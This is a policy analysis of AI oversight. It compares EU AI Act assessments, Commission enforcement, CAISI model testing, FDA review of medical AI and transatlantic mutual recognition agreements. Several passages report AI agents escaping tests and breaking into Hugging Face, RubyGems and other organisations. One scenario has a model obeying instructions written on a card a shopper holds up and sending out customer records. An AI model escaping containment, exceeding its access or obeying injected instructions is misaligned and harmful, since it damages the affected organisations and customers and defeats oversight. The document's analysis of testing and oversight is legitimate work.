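The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to wait for government approval before releasing a model, so a slow review would keep the model off the market. At present a slow review favours the developer, who may release a model unless the government finds a power to stop it. Hashim and colleagues describe the approval requirement as formalising the administration's current approach. That description fits what happened to GPT-5.6, but not the June order, which expressly avoids preclearance.

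A legal approval system would give companies clearer rules than private requests from the White House if it set criteria and deadlines. It would also need enough competent testers. The MONITOR Act relies on independent organisations, so the reliability of the approvals would depend heavily on who chooses and pays those organisations. In Gujarat, private auditors reported far more honestly once the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them.

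The SAFE AI Act would avoid that problem by putting government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let CAISI require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. The bill's one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, released an outline with the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer in November.

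None of these proposals is law, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. This would add private assessors to the American system before Congress has decided how to license or supervise them.

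## How the European and American systems differ

The table compares assessment by a notified body under the AI Act with the tests that CAISI runs under its agreements with developers.

| | Notified-body assessment | CAISI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A finished AI system with a stated purpose, and the provider's procedures | A general AI model, often before release and with fewer safeguards |
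| Trigger | A legal duty, for some biometric systems and many regulated products | A voluntary agreement with the developer |
| Yardstick | The Act's requirements, and standards where they exist | Tasks and benchmarks that CAISI selects, with no pass mark |
| Who tests | The provider, then a notified body that checks the results and can run more tests | Government staff |
| Who pays | The provider | The government |
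| Access | Documents and data, with the model's parameters as a last resort | The model itself, sometimes in a classified environment |
| Output | A certificate, or a refusal with reasons | Feedback to the developer, and sometimes a public report |
| Legal effect | The provider cannot lawfully sell the system without passing | None under the agreement |
| Follow-up | Regular audits, and approval of important changes | Possible further tests after release |

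### Two different questions

A notified body decides whether a system for a stated use meets legal requirements, while CAISI tries to find out what malicious users could do with a general model. If a provider sells a tool for reading shoppers' moods, the notified body has little reason to check whether the model inside it can write malicious software. CAISI has no stated use to assess, so its staff choose dangerous tasks and try to get the model to complete them.

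A 2% rate can mean different things depending on what is being tested. A 2% error rate might be acceptable for a product. But if a model completes a hacking task in 2% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). One success is enough to prove a dangerous ability, while 100 failures may only reflect poor prompts. One error is little evidence of a product's accuracy, and the assessor may need thousands of trials to measure it.

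Each system also has elements that resemble the other. The EU supervises general-purpose models, and the US requires government review of many medical devices that use AI.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. Under the 2024 text, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose this risk. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The provider does not need a certificate, and no notified body takes part.

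The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so it overlaps heavily with CAISI's work. Companies that sign it agree to give the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The company chooses these evaluators, which creates much the same incentive problem as with notified bodies.

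Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that does not sign must still obey the Act. It can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

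Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. *Article 92* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the provider's information is not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The request must give reasons and a deadline, and a provider that refuses faces a fine.

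If the Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the provider to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can also make a provider's promises legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases, Christoph notes. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On paper these powers are much stronger than CAISI's, but the AI Office has few people to use them. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in July, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. The research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

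### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The requests went to more than 30 providers and covered security, access for outside testers and monitoring after release (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The safety team has 38 people, roughly one for each provider.

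The Office then turned to the summer's break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agent breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's model reached three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal proceedings that month or in January.

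The Office is therefore known to have used only the mildest of its new powers, requesting information. That is a reasonable place to start, because it needs evidence before it can justify an evaluation or a fine. But the system depends heavily on companies reporting their own failures. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

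### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

The Act's wording makes it doubtful that the Commission can evaluate models before release, although Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. The definition of a "general-purpose AI model" also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. If an unreleased model falls outside that definition, the Commission cannot evaluate it under Article 92.

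Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around events such as placing a product on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before a product is placed on the market.

The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. The Act's recitals partly support this, because they call for providers to evaluate a model before first placing it on the market. An evaluation duty that began only after release would come too late to prevent much. However, recitals help to interpret a law and cannot override an exemption in its articles.

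The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather data. An agent that accidentally breaks into a real company is operating outside the laboratory, but the break-in is hard to fit into that definition.

The Commission has a better argument when the company already sells the model, because the exemption ends once a model is on the market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach as the company's flagship. If that model was already available in the EU, the exemption should not apply. Once a model is on sale, the Commission can probably also review the company's pre-release tests, since they are part of how the company met Article 55.

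The difficult case under European law is a model that its developer never releases. As the companies read the law, a developer could keep its most dangerous model for internal use and have no obligations to the AI Office under Article 55, though ordinary laws against hacking would still apply. The legislature probably did not intend this, but the wording favours the companies' reading. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic as raising this question. CAISI avoids the problem because its agreements expressly cover unreleased models, but it depends on the developer's consent.

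### How the FDA reviews medical AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, must review many devices before manufacturers may sell them. Like the AI Act, American device law classifies products by their intended use. Software for finding tumours on scans is a medical device, but a photo app that uses the same image-recognition technique is not. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI.

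Most of these devices took a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. New types of device with low or moderate risk have a separate route. The riskiest devices need full approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

Comparing a new product with an older one gives FDA reviewers a concrete reference point, which assessors under the AI Act mostly lack. But small losses can add up. Suppose an approved program finds 90% of tumours, and reviewers accept a new one as equivalent if it finds up to two percentage points fewer. After five generations, each compared only with the last, a program that finds 80% could be on the market. The method makes such a decline possible, though FDA reviewers can look at more than the latest comparison.

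Outside reviewers have a smaller role in the United States than in Europe. Under section 523 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer of an eligible device can hire an FDA-accredited organisation to examine the application and recommend a decision. The FDA then has 30 days to decide. The highest-risk devices are not eligible.

As in the EU, the manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer. In the US, however, the FDA makes every final decision, so a lenient reviewer cannot put a product on the market alone. The FDA's review resembles the re-checks that helped make auditors more honest in Gujarat, though the FDA checks documents and would not normally repeat the measurements. It also duplicates work, and a manufacturer has less reason to pay an outside reviewer if government staff may go through the file again.

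Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without submitting a new application. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of each planned change, the method for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks.

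For instance, the maker of the tumour program could plan to retrain it every year on images from new types of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and require the retrained version to find at least as many tumours as before, without more false alarms. A version that failed would not be released. A plan to detect a different disease would not qualify, because that would change the intended use.

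The AI Act also exempts changes foreseen in the first assessment from reassessment, such as adjustments to the metro software's threshold. The FDA's version is more developed, with a legal procedure and guidance on what a plan must contain. European assessors could adopt much of it, though it would not solve the problem of a supplier's future model either.

### One company, two products

Suppose a Californian company releases a new general-purpose model in March 2028. It also sells software, built on that model, that infers shoppers' emotions from their faces so that shops can choose advertisements. The company sells both products in the EU and the US. It has signed the Code of Practice and has an agreement with CAISI. Suppose also that US law is the same as in December 2026 and that no European standards cover the requirements for the emotion-recognition software.

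| Check | Applies to | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU: the company's own evaluations, with outside evaluators | Model | Dangers nobody thought to test, and errors in reading faces |
| EU: information requests and evaluation by the Commission | Model | Problems in models the Commission has no time to examine |
| EU: notified-body assessment | Product | What the model could do outside the shop |
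| EU: notices to shoppers, and enforcement after sale | Product | Errors that nobody notices or reports |
| US: CAISI's tests | Model | Unfair or inaccurate results in the shop |
| US: the National Security Agency's hacking tests | Model | Every danger except hacking |
| US: the outside safety audit that the administration has asked for | Model | Probably errors in the shop product |
| US: consumer protection and privacy law | Product | Most faults before the product goes on sale |
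| US: FDA review | Neither, without a medical purpose | Both products |

In Europe, the company can release the model without waiting for approval, but the emotion-recognition product needs a certificate. Because the company also built the model, the Commission selects the notified body, which checks whether the software works equally well for different groups and whether shop staff can override it. Since 2 August 2026, shops have had to tell customers that the system is analysing their emotions, as 高 explains. The cameras will also film employees, and the Act bans emotion recognition at work, so the product must exclude staff from its analysis.

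The notified body would find it hard to test whether the software identifies people's emotions correctly. The labels on test photographs usually come from people who looked at the faces and guessed. Software that agrees with 95% of the labels has learned to guess as those people do, and it may still be wrong about an annoyed shopper who smiles out of politeness. The Act's recitals express serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition. A certificate could therefore confirm that a product was carefully tested even though its central idea is doubtful.

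In the US, the company can start selling the shop product without any federal check. The Federal Trade Commission can act later if the company exaggerates the product's accuracy, and some states have privacy laws. Illinois, for example, requires consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry. CAISI might spend weeks testing whether the model can help with a chemical weapon, and the company could improve its safeguards as a result, but that work would not help a shopper whose face the software misreads.

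If the company marketed the software to clinics as a screening tool for depression, the software would be a medical device, even if the model and cameras were unchanged. The FDA would probably have to review it, and in the EU a notified body would assess it under device law.

Suppose a shopper holds up a card with written instructions, and the model follows them and sends customer records to a stranger. CAISI has tested agents for this weakness in simulated environments, but not in this product. In Europe, the notified body should test for it, because Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires protection against inputs designed to mislead a system. In the United States, nobody has to test for it before the sale.

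Updates are a risk under both systems. If the company retrains its model to write better software, the new version may also read older faces less accurately. The model's scores on CAISI's tests could improve while the shop product gets worse. The notified body would find out before the update only if the company realised the change might affect the product and reported it.

### Which failures each system can catch

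Notified-body assessment is best at finding ordinary faults in a known use, such as a high error rate for one group or alerts that staff cannot handle. It puts the burden of proof on the company and can keep a bad product off the market. People who never chose the system, such as shoppers, benefit most. It is poorly suited to a model with thousands of possible uses, because the assessor would not know which requirements to test or what error rate would matter.

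CAISI gets early access to models and can draw on classified knowledge, so its approach is better for detecting rare abilities that could do enormous damage. The AI Office can legally demand access, but its staff is small, and how far its authority extends before a model's release is disputed. CAISI is probably more effective for unreleased models as long as the developer cooperates. If the developer refuses, the Commission has the advantage once the model is on the EU market.

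The summer's incidents exposed a gap in both systems, because testing what a model can do does not ensure that the company contains it during the tests. The Commission has begun to ask about containment, and Constantin reported that the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Inspecting the test environment will help more than a written answer, but the research exemption may hinder inspections.

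The FDA has reviewed many AI medical devices before sale, which weakens the argument that compulsory review is foreign to American law or unworkable for AI. Its reviews have legal consequences, and it has a procedure for updates. Medical devices are easier to review than hiring tools, partly because they have a defined use, clinical evidence and an agency with decades of experience. The US requires such review for software that reads X-rays but has no federal equivalent for software that ranks job applicants. The EU includes hiring software in its high-risk rules but has the provider do the assessment.

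## Legal routes to recognising foreign assessments

A company that sells the same AI system in the EU and the US may have to pay for some tests twice. It can avoid this only if one jurisdiction accepts work done in the other. Accepting a laboratory's measurements is legally very different from accepting its certificate.

### Four things a country can accept

Suppose the provider of the metro's face-recognition software has already hired an American laboratory to test it. The EU could accept the test results as reliable and leave the Lisbon company to decide whether the error rates are low enough. It could recognise the laboratory as competent to do the Lisbon company's job, which is to apply the AI Act and issue the EU certificate. It could accept a certificate that the laboratory had issued under American or international criteria. Or it could treat American rules as equivalent to its own,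 so that software that complied with them could also be sold in the EU.

| What the country accepts | What it needs first | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A test report | A full account of the method, and proof that the laboratory tested the same version | Repeating the measurement |
| An assessor's competence | An agreement, and a foreign authority that supervises the assessor | Direct supervision of the assessor |
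| A certificate | Shared criteria, and confidence in how foreign assessors apply them | Its own decision on each product |
| Foreign rules as equivalent | Laws with the same aims, and comparable enforcement | Applying its own rules to the imported product |

Under most mutual recognition agreements, the importing country accepts a foreign assessor's competence to check exports against the importing country's rules, and changes neither those rules nor its procedures. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130 of these agreements. They found only two cases of countries recognising each other's rules: the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Even the Australia and New Zealand arrangement has permanent exemptions for therapeutic goods, radio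 devices and road vehicles.

### Article 39 and recital 127

Article 39 of the AI Act deals only with competence. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 39*, an assessor established under the law of a non-EU country may do the work of a notified body if two conditions hold:

- The EU has concluded an agreement with that country.
- The assessor meets the requirements of Article 31 or ensures "an equivalent level of compliance".

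The second condition needs its alternative because Article 31 requires a notified body to be established under the law of a member state, and a foreign assessor is not. The foreign assessor would still have to apply the AI Act's requirements in full. Under Article 39, it "may" be approved but has no right to approval, and the article does not specify who would grant it. The 2026 amendment left Article 39 unchanged.

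Article 39 also does not specify what the agreement must cover. The explanatory text in Recital 127 is clearer, referring to an agreement "to that extent", meaning one that covers the assessments in question, so an existing treaty on toys or pressure vessels would not be enough. The recital calls on the European Commission to explore international instruments and pursue mutual recognition agreements but sets no deadline.

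A foreign assessor can also enter the EU market without a treaty, by setting up a company in a member state and applying there to become a notified body. BSI kept its European business this way after Brexit ended the status of British notified bodies, and now certifies medical devices through a Dutch subsidiary.

A notified body in Lisbon could also subcontract some tests to an American laboratory and remain responsible for the results. The Act requires subcontractors to meet Article 31, which read literally would exclude any laboratory not established under a member state's law. A more sensible reading would apply only the conditions on competence, independence and confidentiality, but a cautious notified body would ask its national authority first.

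### What trade law requires

Recital 127 mentions the EU's commitments under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty in force since 1995. Article 6 of that treaty requires members to accept the results of each other's conformity assessments "whenever possible", even when the procedures differ. But the importing country must first be satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. It can ask for consultations on the assessor's competence, and it can limit acceptance to assessors that the exporting country's government has designated.

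The treaty also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks, and to let foreign assessors take part in their procedures on equal terms. It calls on them to give "positive consideration" to treating foreign rules as equivalent. These provisions do not oblige the EU to reach an agreement.

The treaty is stricter about discrimination. A member may not give foreign products worse access to assessment than comparable domestic ones, or make its procedures stricter than necessary for adequate confidence that products comply. The United States could therefore complain if EU rules made American providers wait longer for a certificate than European ones. It would have a much weaker case if the EU rejected a CAISI report as proof of compliance with the AI Act, because CAISI tests for other things.

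The treaty applies to goods, so it is also uncertain how much AI it covers. A lift with an AI safety component is clearly a good. A CV-ranking tool that employers use through a website looks more like a service, and services fall under a different WTO agreement with looser rules on recognition.

### Whether any agreement covers AI

The EU has mutual recognition agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, according to the European Commission. Each agreement covers specific sectors. The one with New Zealand covers products including machinery, medical devices and pressure equipment, according to an OECD list. None of the seven has a chapter on AI, and the EU does not appear to be negotiating one.

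The closest thing to a negotiation concerns cybersecurity. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025), the two sides promised to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity and to make conformity assessment easier in more industrial sectors, but they did not mention the assessment of AI. Ten months later, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE was still asking them to start with a small trial. Its *A practical path to EU US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026) proposed one based on radio equipment, in which each side would accept test results for agreed requirements in a few product categories.

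The joint statement also confirmed that American assessors can act as notified bodies for every essential requirement of the EU's radio equipment law. During the transitional period, the AI Act lets bodies notified under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which include the radio equipment law, check AI requirements. American radio laboratories probably cannot use this provision to assess AI in radio products, because the 1998 agreement covers radio law and not the AI Act. Even if they could, it would make little difference, since radio law mostly requires outside assessment for reasons other than health and safety, and products assessed only for those reasons are not high-risk.

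### Which parts of the 1998 EU-US agreement worked

The EU and the United States finished negotiating the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* in June 1997 and signed it on 18 May 1998, according to the FDA. In Article 2, each side agreed to accept assessments by the other's bodies against "the importing Party's requirements". An American laboratory would therefore test a radio against European rules before the manufacturer shipped it to Europe.

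The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) has six sector annexes, which had very different outcomes.

| Annex | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | In operation |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (interference between devices) | In operation |
| Electrical safety | Did not work |
| Recreational craft | Out of operation since 2006 |
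| Manufacturing practice for medicines | Did not work at first; the two sides revived it in 2017 |
| Medical devices | Did not work |

Correia de Brito and colleagues found that by 2016 only the first two annexes worked, and that these covered about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had expected. They attribute the general popularity of telecoms agreements to the need for equipment to work together and to supply chains in which delays are expensive. It probably also helped that laboratories on both sides can measure radio emissions with similar instruments and compare them with a numerical limit. The two sides built up the system gradually, and the early decisions in USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* amended the transitional arrangements and listed assessors for the two successful annexes.

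Recognition failed in electrical safety largely because the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, insisted on approving laboratories itself. In medical devices, the FDA was to use European assessors' inspection reports on quality systems and some of their product evaluations (Federal Register, 1998). The FDA first wanted to establish that those assessors worked to its own standard, and the two sides were still writing progress reports on the medical device annex at the end of 2002.

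The medicines annex succeeded on the second attempt. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer powers to rely on foreign inspections, and American and European officials then spent years observing each other's inspectorates. A rewritten annex took effect in November 2017, and by July 2019 the FDA had recognised every member state's inspectorate for human medicines. Under this annex each side relied on public inspectors, whereas the failed annex on devices relied partly on private companies.

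This history suggests that a recognition agreement for AI is more likely to work if it covers a narrow subject with agreed measurements. It also suggests that signing a treaty achieves little if the regulators who must use it are not convinced.

### How Switzerland lost recognition for medical devices

The EU's broadest mutual recognition agreement is with Switzerland. It covers 20 product sectors, which account for 76% of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The agreement works because Switzerland keeps its product rules equivalent to the EU's, so both sides have to update it when the EU changes a law.

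The EU's new medical device regulation began to apply in May 2021. Switzerland had adopted matching rules, but the EU refused to update the mutual recognition agreement between them because the two sides had not settled wider institutional questions, such as how to resolve disputes. Swiss device manufacturers then needed an assessor and an authorised representative inside the EU. Swiss authorities also lost access to the EU's joint market surveillance, which made it harder for them to respond quickly to unsafe devices.

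Recognition lapsed because of a political dispute, not because the Swiss rules or assessors had become worse. A company that relies on a foreign assessor therefore takes on a risk that it cannot reduce by making a better product.

The AI Act could create the same problem in more sectors. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) found that the Act affects 12 of the agreement's 20 sectors and that the agreement does not cover the Act's requirements. For example, a Swiss body can assess a lift for the EU market, but if an AI camera keeps the doors from closing on people, the manufacturer will need a second assessment by a body in the EU. The overview gave August 2027 as the expected start date, but the 2026 amendment moved the date for Annex I products to August 2028 and treated machinery, one of the 12 sectors, separately.

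The EU and Switzerland signed an updated agreement on 2 March 2026 as part of a larger package, according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026), but it is not yet in force. It would require Switzerland to keep up with EU law in the sectors the agreement covers and would add arbitration. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a joint committee could add new chapters by consensus, so the two sides could include AI without negotiating a new treaty.

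Switzerland would first need equivalent rules on AI in its product laws. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, the country still had no general AI law in October 2026 and planned to consult in spring 2027 on a bill to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention. The convention protects human rights and democracy but lacks the AI Act's detailed product requirements.

### One audit for several regulators

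Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit covers the requirements of several countries, without their regulators having to recognise each other's rules or decisions. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States tested the program from 2014 to 2016 and have run it fully since 2017. A manufacturer hires an approved auditing organisation, which checks its quality management system against ISO 13485, the international standard for device manufacturers, and the particular requirements of each participating country in which the manufacturer sells.

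Each regulator then decides how to use the report. Since 2019, Canada has required manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices to take part. The FDA accepts the audit in place of its routine inspections but still inspects a factory when it has a particular concern. The regulators jointly assess the auditing organisations, so none has to rely entirely on another country's supervision.

The EU is only an observer in the Medical Device Single Audit Program, but 2020 guidance from its Medical Device Coordination Group lets notified bodies consider the programme's reports when they plan and carry out surveillance audits. The notified body remains responsible for its conclusions, but it may not need to re-examine procedures that the programme's auditors have already examined.

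The shared audit programme for medical devices would be the easiest precedent to copy for AI. The Act already requires an audit of the provider's quality management system, and a shared auditor could check EN 18286 along with other countries' requirements. Copying the programme would save less work on assessing the product itself, because it does not replace the review of a device's design and clinical evidence.

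### Why the Common Criteria arrangement became narrower

The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, a national authority issues the certificate, and the other members of a mutual recognition arrangement accept it. The criteria have seven assurance levels, each requiring more scrutiny than the last. From 2000, members recognised certificates up to level 4.

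A revised arrangement of September 2014 narrowed this recognition. Members now recognise certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile", which is a shared set of security requirements and tests for one type of product. Without such a profile, they generally recognise certificates only up to level 2. The transition to these rules ended in 2017. The United States had pushed for this approach after finding that evaluations at the higher levels were slow and hard to compare. For example, two laboratories could both award level 4 to firewalls after testing different security features.

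A certificate for an AI system could have the same weakness, because the draft standard on risk management lets each provider set its own limit on false alerts. The members of the Common Criteria arrangement already shared evaluation criteria, but still had to agree on tests for each type of product before they trusted each other's certificates.

### International accreditation

Accreditation bodies have their own network of mutual recognition. They examine each other, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. Until January 2026, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered bodies that accredit laboratories and inspectors, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered those that accredit certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation then took over the work of both.

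This helps the Lisbon company choose an American laboratory. If an American member of the network has accredited a laboratory to test face-recognition software, the company has good evidence that the laboratory can do those tests properly. The WTO treaty also requires countries to take accreditation into account as an indication of competence.

But the network cannot bind regulators. Its members are accreditation bodies, which cannot change what a law requires, and the AI Act requires notification by a member state. Inside the EU, by contrast, a 2008 regulation requires national authorities to accept accreditation from other member states.

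### What a provider can do with a CAISI evaluation today

A provider cannot submit a CAISI evaluation in place of a conformity assessment. The United States has no agreement with the EU that would satisfy Article 39, and CAISI neither issues certificates nor tests for the Act's requirements.

Without EU recognition, the provider can still submit CAISI's evaluation as evidence, but the notified body decides how much weight to give it. If the EU recognised CAISI's results under an agreement, the notified body would have to accept them within the limits of that agreement.

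Take the Californian company whose software infers shoppers' emotions from their faces. Suppose CAISI has tested agents built on the company's model and measured how often they follow hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. This is relevant to the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. The company could use the result as follows:

1. It includes the report in the technical documentation, with the date, the model version and the method.
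2. It explains how the tested version differs from the product. CAISI often tests models with some safeguards removed, so the result may describe a model that no shop will use.
3. It tests the finished product itself, for example by holding up cards with written instructions in front of the shop's cameras.
4. The notified body compares the two sets of results and decides whether it needs more tests.

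At best, the CAISI report would let the notified body spend less time on the general model and more on the shop product. It would not help with most of the assessment, including whether the software reads older faces less accurately and whether staff can override it.

The company may also be unable to share the report. CAISI can test in classified environments, and a European assessor cannot give much weight to a result without knowing the tasks. If the provider bought its model from another company, the feedback went to the model's developer instead. The provider's written agreement with the supplier should therefore cover foreign test reports, which the 2026 amendment does not specifically mention.

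Anyone can use CAISI's public evaluations, including as evidence against a provider. If a European company builds a high-risk agent on one of the DeepSeek models that CAISI found easy to hijack, the notified body has good reason to require further tests. The company would also struggle to argue that it could not have known about the risk.

A CV-ranking tool needs no outside assessor, so its provider decides how much weight to give the evaluation. A market surveillance authority can later examine that decision.

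A CAISI evaluation is more useful under the separate rules for general-purpose models, because Article 55 covers many of the same risks. The developer could include the results in its report to the AI Office. The Office would not have to accept them and could still evaluate the model itself.

The metro provider would benefit more from a different part of NIST, which has tested face-recognition software for many years and publishes error rates, including by demographic group. Those figures are directly relevant to the accuracy of the model inside the metro system, though NIST did not collect its test photographs at metro entrances.

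### Whether the EU should recognise foreign assessors

Supporters of recognition argue first that it reduces costs. ECIPE's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* cites a 2016 survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters, who reported over 2,300 problems with conformity assessment. More than 90% of these problems stemmed at least partly from procedural obstacles, not just from the difficulty of meeting the technical rules. Recognition is meant to remove such obstacles, but the survey does not show how many it removes, and Correia de Brito and colleagues found that governments rarely report on how their agreements work.

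Scarce expertise is probably the better argument for recognising foreign assessments of AI systems. The EU has few assessors who understand both biometric systems and general-purpose models, and recognition would let it use specialists elsewhere. But recognition would come too late for the requirements that start in December 2027, since the 1998 agreement took four years to negotiate and most of its annexes were still not working nearly two decades later.

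TACD, an alliance of European and American consumer organisations, argued in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that recognition weakens oversight and helps industry evade the rules. It objected especially to the 1998 annex on medical devices, which passed public duties to private bodies abroad. The annex never worked, so nobody found out whether these concerns were justified.

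Under agreements that recognise foreign assessors' competence, the importing country keeps its own rules, but these protect people only if assessors apply them properly. Women with PIP breast implants spent years suing a German certifier in French courts, and people harmed by a faulty AI system could find it even harder to sue an assessor in California.

Recognition would also give providers more assessors to choose from, including lenient ones. A government that wants its companies to export has little reason to withdraw approval from an assessor that helps them export. Joint supervision, as in the single audit programme, and a right to contest individual assessors, as in the updated Swiss agreement, would each reduce this risk. The EU should also require foreign assessors to tell notified bodies about certificates they refuse. Otherwise, a provider refused a certificate abroad could apply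 to a notified body in the EU without disclosing the refusal.

Political distrust may be the hardest obstacle. The Swiss case showed that the EU will let recognition lapse during a wider dispute. Even DIGITALEUROPE, which supports a transatlantic agreement, expects interference and asked for "institutional firebreaks" to keep work on cybersecurity separate from other arguments about digital policy.

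An agreement on AI assessors would also be one-sided at present. American assessors could certify emotion-recognition software for the EU, but the United States has no matching federal requirement for European assessors to check. If Congress passes one of the bills that rely on licensed private assessors, the two sides will have more to offer each other. Until then, the EU can act without a treaty by letting notified bodies use good foreign test reports and by publishing guidance on how to judge them.

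## When a test result from one country can be relied on in another

Suppose an American laboratory reports that the Californian company's emotion-recognition software followed hostile instructions in 8% of trials. Before the Lisbon company relies on that figure as a notified body, it needs to know whether its own staff would have got roughly the same result and whether the trials resembled situations that occur in a shop. Treaties and accreditation can help show that the laboratory is competent, but they cannot establish either point for a particular test.

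*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, contains much of the current advice on such tests. The Network brings together government testing bodies from nine countries, including the United States, and the EU.

### An agreed definition of what the test measures

Two tests with the same name can measure different things. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for "alignment" on a benchmark called GDPx, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks where the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported the score but still found the model "pretty misaligned", partly because it often failed to work out what the user wanted. Both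 assessments can be right, since asking permission and understanding a request are separate abilities. A foreign regulator who learned only that Astra led on alignment would not know which abilities the benchmark measured.

The Network's guidance therefore asks evaluators to write a precise definition of what they are measuring before they start, list what it leaves out and measure its components separately. This is hard for a term like "unsafe answers", because a laboratory has to decide whether to count an answer that gives a warning and then half the instructions. Laws also differ between countries. For example, growing cannabis at home is legal in most of Canada and a crime in Japan. Laboratories in both countries could agree to count answers that contain usable growing instructions, and leave each government to decide whether such answers are a problem.

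### Evidence that the score predicts the harm

A model that answers exam questions about viruses has shown knowledge, but it may not help an untrained person in a laboratory. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing people who have the model with people who have only an internet search. Without such evidence, a foreign authority cannot tell how much danger a high exam score represents.

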